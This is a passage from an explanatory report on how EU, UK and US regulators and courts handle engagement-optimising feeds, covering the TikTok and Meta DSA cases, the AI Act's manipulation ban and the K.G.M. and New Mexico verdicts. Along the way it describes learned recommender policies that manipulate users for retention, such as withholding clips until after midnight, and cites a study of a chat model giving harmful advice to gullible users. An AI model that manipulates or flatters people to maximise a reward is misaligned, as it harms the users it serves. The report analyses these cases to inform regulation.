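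Even so, a lawsuit produced far more detail than the duty to publish assessments had. The two could work together, because a regulator who learns from a lawsuit that a company measures late-night use can demand its figures for Europe.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has made several preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA, two of which directly concern engagement optimisation. The first, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission considers that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that users can too easily dismiss the screen-time tools. It cited TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research,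 and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction.

TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July 2026 the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and the company could be fined up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

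The second TikTok finding, from November 2026, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in a sad or troubling subject by showing more and more of it. The European Commission gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. Martin reports that investigators reviewed some 20,000 videos, advised by psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in how such systems are designed. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm came from repetition. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

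The investigators may well have been right about that, since they were testing what the feed does. But their evidence can't show whether TikTok's system plans ahead or would produce the same rabbit holes by predicting only the user's next reaction. They also kept their methods secret to stop platforms from gaming the tests, which makes sense but prevents other researchers from checking the results.

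The Commission says pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the user's request. The independent audit described earlier found the button more effective than skipping videos. Both can be true, because officials said the button stops working after a while.

To comply, TikTok would have to make the recommender rely more on what users explicitly ask for. Bot Mutiny, quoting the Commission's press release, adds that TikTok should stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping that signal would end the reward for keeping people watching when they are too tired to swipe. It wouldn't prevent every rabbit hole, since a teenager who likes one extreme-diet video after another also gives explicit signals. TikTok could find out how much the change helps by trying it on a random group of adults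 first.

TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says that users have direct control over what they see, as Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* On 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described its findings as preliminary. TikTok may examine the evidence and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

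The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk. It doesn't have to prove that the feed made anyone ill, so even a final decision against TikTok would reveal little about how many people the feed has hurt. The Commission also says that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly.

Dittmer complains that enforcement is slow and that regulators must prove a breach without clear standards. Officials spent two and a half years developing their methods for the rabbit-hole case, and a system that retrains daily would have changed hundreds of times in that time. Dittmer would rather make companies prove that their designs are safe. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would make the rules somewhat clearer by stopping platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content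 to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some manipulative systems outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main clause, Article 5(1)(a), has five elements:

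1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

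The invented Reward Report for the video app is a test case. The app's policy, which was rewarded for retention, held back favourite creators' clips until after midnight, though nobody at the company had intended this.

The first element is clearly present. The clips aren't subliminal, because viewers can see them, so the second element depends on the word "purposefully". If the purpose has to be the designers', the ban exempts almost everything that a policy learns by trial and error. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the Commission interpreted the clause more broadly. Under that interpretation, a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques get good ratings from people. The Commission is more lenient about incidental behaviour that the provider has taken proper steps to prevent. The guidelines don't bind the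 courts, which will ultimately decide what the clause means.

A court could examine what the policy is for without having to establish what anyone intended. Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering by comparing a policy with the one the system would have learned if its choices couldn't change people. Engineers could make a similar comparison by retraining the app's policy without any reward for retention. If the retrained policy didn't hold back the clips, that would be good evidence that the original policy did so to bring people back.

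The third element requires only an effect, so the company's good intentions don't help it here. Viewers don't know that the app is withholding the clips they came for, and not knowing plausibly impairs their decision about when to stop. The company could test this by telling a random group of viewers about the withholding and seeing whether they went to bed earlier than other viewers.

The fourth element requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have done, which the holdout group provides. Among a million users, the policy adds about 1,300 heavy late-night viewers to the 10,000 there would have been anyway. For any one of these 11,300 viewers, the chance that the policy caused the habit is only about one in nine. The clause covers groups as well as individuals, which makes this kind of evidence more useful to a regulator than to a single claimant.

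Whether the harm is significant depends on how long it lasts. One late night probably wouldn't count, but months of lost sleep might. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate over time.

A second clause, Article 5(1)(b), applies to systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so the word "purposefully" doesn't restrict it, and a policy that kept 14-year-olds awake would be easier to prohibit. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chat model learned to give harmful advice to users who seemed gullible or too dependent on it. The second clause lists neither trait, so a regulator would need to use the first clause against such a model.

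The ban is also a poor way to discover harm because it doesn't require anyone to look for it. A company that runs no holdout group never finds out that the third and fourth elements are present. The Act does require makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and the 2025 code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation as one. That duty is relevant to chat assistants but not to most feeds.

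### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closer to requiring a search for unknown harms, at least for children. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to those children, including how algorithms affect the risks and how features such as autoplay increase children's use. The Act names some kinds of harmful content, such as material that encourages suicide or eating disorders. It also covers "non-designated content", meaning any other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in Britain. A company that finds such content must tell the regulator, Ofcom, what kind it is and how common it is.

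A harm missing from the official list can therefore still reach the regulator. Ofcom has identified two kinds of non-designated content: material that stigmatises body types and material that promotes depression and despair. These are close to the subjects of the Commission's rabbit-hole case. But the category still refers to content, so it would be awkward to apply to football clips that keep a child awake. The Act's definition of harm helps a little, because it includes harm from the way content reaches people, such as repeated exposure. The duty to notify Ofcom also works only if the company looks properly and admits what it finds.

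Burnat and Davidson explain that a 2025 Ofcom consultation recommended that companies collect safety metrics when they test recommenders on their live services. Suppose a new ranker increases watch time by 0.4 per cent and raises the share of harmful videos in children's feeds from 0.50 to 0.55 per cent. A team that records only watch time would launch it, whereas a team that records both figures would have to decide whether to accept a tenth more harmful videos, and would leave a record of that decision.

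Safety metrics of this kind are cheap for a company that already runs A/B tests, and they catch a harm before most users encounter it. They would miss an effect on sleep unless the company counted late-night use as well. (Companies may also learn to game them, as the analysis of audit scores showed.)

### California's law on addictive feeds

American states have mostly restricted feeds rather than requiring companies to study them. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, prohibits services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. With some exceptions, the term covers any feed in which a service selects or orders user-shared media using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. This definition includes adaptive rankers, bandits and RL, and the state doesn't have to show that a particular feed is harmful. From January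 2027, services must also take reasonable steps to work out which users are minors.

The Act would have produced new information by requiring companies to publish each year how many minors used their service and how many had a parent's consent for an addictive feed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the Act on First Amendment free-speech grounds. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked this disclosure duty and the limits on notifications at night and during school hours, but did not block the restriction on feeds.

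A federal appeals court largely agreed in September 2025, although it blocked a separate rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. It held that NetChoice couldn't argue on its members' behalf that their feeds were protected speech, because that depends on how each company's algorithm works. A feed might be protected if it conveys the company's own editorial choices, but might not be if it only responds to users' behaviour.

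Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own challenges in November 2025. A company that wants to show that its feed is expressive will probably have to give evidence about what the algorithm optimises and how much of the result people at the company chose. Attributing more of the result to its own editorial judgement makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody there could have known what the feed would do.

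## Court cases and the question of foreseeability

Regulators try to make companies look for harm in advance. People already harmed by a feed can sue for damages, which may force the company to hand over internal documents and its executives to testify. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman, and a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case about children.

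The services in these cases combine several kinds of system. Instagram's main feed is an adaptive ranker, and YouTube's recommender includes an RL policy. But the young woman's lawyers focused on features such as endless scroll, which don't learn.

### Negligence, defects and warnings

*Negligence* is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. A restaurant is negligent if its cook leaves chicken in a warm kitchen overnight and a customer who eats it falls ill. A *product-defect* claim is about the product itself, so a ladder that snaps under an ordinary adult is defective even if the factory tested it carefully. A *failure-to-warn* claim is that the company should have told people about a danger they were unlikely to notice.

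Gilbert and colleagues apply these ideas to RL. Under strict liability, the producer is responsible for the harm a system causes, even if its designers never intended it. Under negligence, designers are at fault only if they acted irresponsibly in light of harms they could have foreseen and prevented. Even under strict liability, a claimant must usually prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

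A harm can be legally foreseeable even if nobody predicted it, because the test is what a reasonable company would have realised. Harm from bacteria, for example, is foreseeable even to a cook who never thought about them, because a reasonable cook would have. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors applied this test to the failure-to-warn claim by deciding whether Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when minors used it in foreseeable ways. They could answer "yes" without finding that Meta actually knew.

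The company can also be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so the restaurant can't escape liability by showing that the bacteria were a rare species.

### Applying the test to a learned policy

Whether a harm seems foreseeable depends on how generally a court describes it. This matters most for RL because designers are least able to predict the tactics a policy will learn. In the invented Reward Report, the video app's policy held back favourite creators' clips until after midnight. A sensible description of the risk is that a policy rewarded for bringing people back may keep some of them up late. That is specific enough to suggest the precaution of comparing late-night viewing with a holdout group's and stopping if it rises.

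R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that claimants should first have to identify a design decision, a danger the company could have foreseen in it and a reasonable precaution the company failed to take. They should then have to link that failure to their injury. Suppose a rival company released the same policy without monitoring it. A claimant could name the retention reward as the design decision, lost sleep as the foreseeable danger and a holdout group as the missing precaution. The causal link would be harder to prove, because a company with no holdout group has no comparison to disclose. The company in the Reward Report has a better defence, because it kept a holdout group and halted the rollout after six weeks.

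Gilbert and colleagues are more pessimistic about existing law. They argue that causation tests often fail for automated systems because nobody can trace a black-box model's decisions to something its makers could have anticipated. RL makes this harder because the policy keeps changing. They expect Reward Reports to help by recording the alternatives designers considered and the risks of each, which would make later harms more foreseeable and give courts a standard of care.

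Reports could also help divide blame. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area. Designers might be at fault for not documenting the behaviour, planners for approving the fleet despite documented risks, or managers for hiding the documents.

The exact tactics a system will learn are hard to foresee, but a court may not need to trace them. Even someone who doesn't understand the inside of a neural network can realise that a system rewarded for minutes watched may keep some people watching for too long. Published simulations of user tampering also make it harder for a designer to claim that the risk was unknown.

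A Reward Report could become evidence against the company that wrote it. The "should have known" test reduces the advantage of staying ignorant but doesn't remove it. American juries can award *punitive damages* for especially bad conduct. California usually requires malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes conscious disregard for people's safety. Half of the Los Angeles award was punitive. A company that had never studied the danger might have avoided that half, though perhaps not the rest.

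### The Los Angeles trial

The claimant, identified in court papers as K.G.M. and called Kaley by her lawyers, was 20 at the time of the trial. According to Fortune (2026), she said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She blamed the services for worsening her mental health, including anxiety and depression. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were also defendants but settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

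The claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) let the case go to trial. Her ruling described K.G.M.'s testimony that Instagram's endless scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. It also described an expert witness's conclusion that such features could cause harms like hers.

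Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference because K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service. Her expert on warnings replied that warnings should be large and prominent. Her mother, who learned of the dangers from a television programme long after K.G.M. began using the apps, testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier. Kuhl left the jury to decide what had caused the harm.

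Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified. Internal records can establish what a company knew. Examples made public through other lawsuits include Instagram's survey of bad experiences and TikTok's studies of late-night use.

On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn. Daily Journal reports that the vote was 10–2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and 9–3 on damages. A civil verdict in California needs only nine of twelve jurors. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta and 30 per cent from Google. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

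The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, so jurors presumably believed the companies knew of a danger and disregarded it. The verdict therefore doesn't show how a jury would treat a harm that a company had honestly failed to notice.

Meta argued in its defence that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. Both also argued that any harm came from other people's posts.

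In June, Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features caused the harm regardless of content. A judge ruling on such a request decides whether the evidence can support the verdict, not whether she would have reached it herself. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google said it planned to appeal too.

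### Endless scroll and the recommendation algorithm

Endless scroll loads more posts when a user nears the bottom of the page, and autoplay starts the next video automatically. Both follow fixed rules and would work the same way in a feed sorted by date. A recommendation algorithm learns from users' behaviour and selects which post or video comes next.

K.G.M. complained about all three, but the jury could not treat them alike. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) explains that the judge therefore told jurors they could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. The verdict is about harmful design and provides little evidence about what a ranker or an RL policy learned to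 recommend.

The verdict doesn't identify the harmful feature. The form asked jurors about the "design or operation" of Instagram as a whole, so their answers don't show whether K.G.M. would still have been harmed without endless scroll.

The features are also hard to separate in practice, because endless scroll keeps few people scrolling if the next post is dull. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who has advised Meta, switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, Sataua (2026) quotes him as saying that algorithms "change the whole nature of it". Some of the harm that people attribute to endless scroll may therefore depend on the ranking that jurors had to disregard.

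The distinction could be difficult to draw for the video app's midnight tactic. A claimant could argue that the timing caused the harm, whatever the clips contained. The company would reply that deciding when to show a creator's clip is part of recommending it. Under the Los Angeles instruction, the company might well win, even though its policy had learned to keep people up.

A federal appeals court took a different approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged 10, died after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of the "Blackout Challenge", a trend in which people choke themselves. The court allowed claims about the algorithm to proceed because it considered the recommendations to be TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. This reasoning makes it easier to sue over a learned policy, but it also gives the company a basis for arguing that the First Amendment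 protects its recommendations as speech.

### New Mexico's orders and the states' settlement

New Mexico has won two large cases against Meta in 2026. In the one about children, the state alleged that Instagram's algorithms had recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In March the jury set penalties of $375 million after finding that Meta knew it was harming children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services.

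On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and required Meta to show warnings, hide like counts and restrict AI chatbots.

That order left autoplay, endless scroll and recommendations unchanged. Biedscheid reasoned that restricting only Meta would harm the company because its competitors use the same features. This concern about fair competition does not establish that the features are safe. The required changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. The two sums total $942 million, less than 2 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big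 Tech review* (2026) gives as roughly $60 billion.

The much larger order that made news in October and November came from the other case, in which a different jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about their data, misinformation and hate speech. The penalty is for what Meta told users, not for how it ranked their feeds. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The maximum was therefore about $219 billion, but on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026) adds that the debt grows by 15 per cent a year until Meta pays it.

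A third trial began on 18 August in a federal court in Oakland, where California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of harming children. It was due to last until October, but on 26 August Meta settled with more than 50 state and territorial attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta will pay $12 billion, and about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar obligations.

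Under the settlement, Meta must limit teenagers' access and notifications at night, hide like counts by default and offer teenagers a chronological feed without personalisation. It doesn't address endless scroll, and Meta can keep personalised ranking for teenagers who don't switch it off.

The chronological option will reveal little about harm by itself, because the teenagers who choose it will differ from those who don't. Meta could learn more by prompting a random half of teenagers to try it and comparing the two halves, including those who ignored the prompt. Even this comparison might miss lasting effects, since turning the algorithm off in the experiment on X's feeds did not reverse the political changes associated with it.

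### Do the verdicts penalise speech?

Critics of the Los Angeles verdict argue that the jury punished editorial choices. Calvert collects several versions of this argument. The columnist David French writes that social media delivers speech, not a drug. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky points out that all media try to hold people's attention, as novels and television series do with cliffhangers.

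The R Street Institute worries most about ranking, which determines what information reaches an audience. If a company is liable whenever its recommendations expose someone to harmful material, it has a reason to remove lawful but controversial posts. Large companies can survive years of lawsuits, but small ones may restrict what they show to avoid being sued.

Kuhl answered that endless scroll differs from a publisher's choice of what to include because it affects how people use the service, whatever the posts contain. The R Street Institute accepts a version of this distinction, drawn from *Lemmon v. Snap*. The claimants in that case alleged that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court let them sue over the design because Snap's duty to make a reasonably safe product did not depend on its role in publishing users'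 posts.

A company could apply the same distinction in an experiment by adding a "show more" button for a random group of users while leaving the ranking unchanged. If those users slept more than other users, the company would have evidence of harm from endless scroll that did not depend on which posts were available.

A cliffhanger is the same for every reader, whereas a feed learns what keeps each person watching. This difference offers a reply to Chemerinsky, but it depends on personalised recommendations, which the Los Angeles jury could not treat as a ground for liability. The speech objection is therefore stronger against claims about the learning system than against claims about endless scroll, although the learning system may do more of the harm.

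The courts have not resolved the matter. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that features that fall outside Section 230 because they are the company's own contribution should gain First Amendment protection as the company's own expression. But in August 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, which casts doubt on whether courts will accept this argument. Settlements avoid the question. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports concerns that some of the states' terms would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them.

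The distinction is harder still to apply to chat assistants, because a flattering answer is both the harmful behaviour and the speech. The R Street Institute regards most AI development as editorial decision-making, but accepts that a company that markets a chatbot as a companion may struggle to deny responsibility for foreseeable reliance on it. A claimant could also focus on a decision the company made before the chatbot gave any answers, such as adding thumbs-up ratings to the reward without testing for flattery.

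### Does the science support them?

The scientific objection is that nobody has shown that social media causes mental illness in the way the verdict implies. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, quoted by Calvert, notes that K.G.M. suffered domestic abuse as a young child, that parenting affects how social media influences children, and that most children who use it have no severe problems. Her testimony about what harmed her is weak evidence, because people often misjudge why they became ill.

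The legal reply is that the jury had to decide whether negligence was a *substantial factor* in the harm, not whether it was the only cause. Childhood abuse and a compulsive feed can both be substantial factors, and abuse may make a child more vulnerable to the feed. A company that injures a vulnerable person generally has to pay for the injury even if a more resilient person would have been unharmed. A feed can also seriously harm a few children even if most are fine.

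Some experts do think the features matter. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told ABC News that autoplay, endless scroll and recommendations had played a very important role in adolescents' problematic use. But she grouped recommendations with the fixed features, so her statement doesn't show how much harm endless scroll would do alone.

These replies may be enough to defend the verdict, but they do not make it a scientific finding. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed with K.G.M. after considering her history, but nobody could observe how she would have fared had she grown up without autoplay. The verdict therefore does not prove that feeds are addictive, and a successful appeal on free-speech grounds would not prove that they are safe.

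Better data would not help every claimant. Even with the video app's holdout figures, a heavy late-night viewer could show only about a one in nine chance that the policy had caused their harm. To win, they would need further evidence, such as a log showing that the app had withheld the clips they kept looking for.

### What lawsuits reveal, and what they miss

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath about what they knew. Outside auditors can do neither, and an internal researcher may understandably be reluctant to question the chief executive. In a case about an RL policy, a claimant could request the reward function, the alternatives staff rejected, the results for holdout groups and any messages about them. Together these could show whether anyone anticipated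 the harm.

The public may never see this evidence. Settlements ended the Oakland trial before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection. In the Los Angeles case, Meta settled on 30 October 2026, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap followed on 2 November. A company has the most reason to settle when the unpublished evidence is damaging, so the cases that reach a verdict may not include the most damaging evidence.

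The states' settlement creates an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, which is more access than most outside researchers get. Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers will therefore probably not see the figures.

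Even a full public trial gives a partial picture. Each side presents the documents that help it, and a study that found no harm may interest neither the claimant's lawyers nor the newspapers. Lawsuits also start with people who believe a service has hurt them. K.G.M.'s mother learned of the danger from television, so others had already warned about it. Someone whose opinions a policy has gradually changed may never suspect it, and so may never sue.

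The delay is also long. K.G.M. began using YouTube at 6 and won her case at 20. A ranker retrained every night would have gone through about 5,000 versions in that time. Unless the company kept the old versions and their training data, no expert could rerun the system she used as a child to find out what it had learned.
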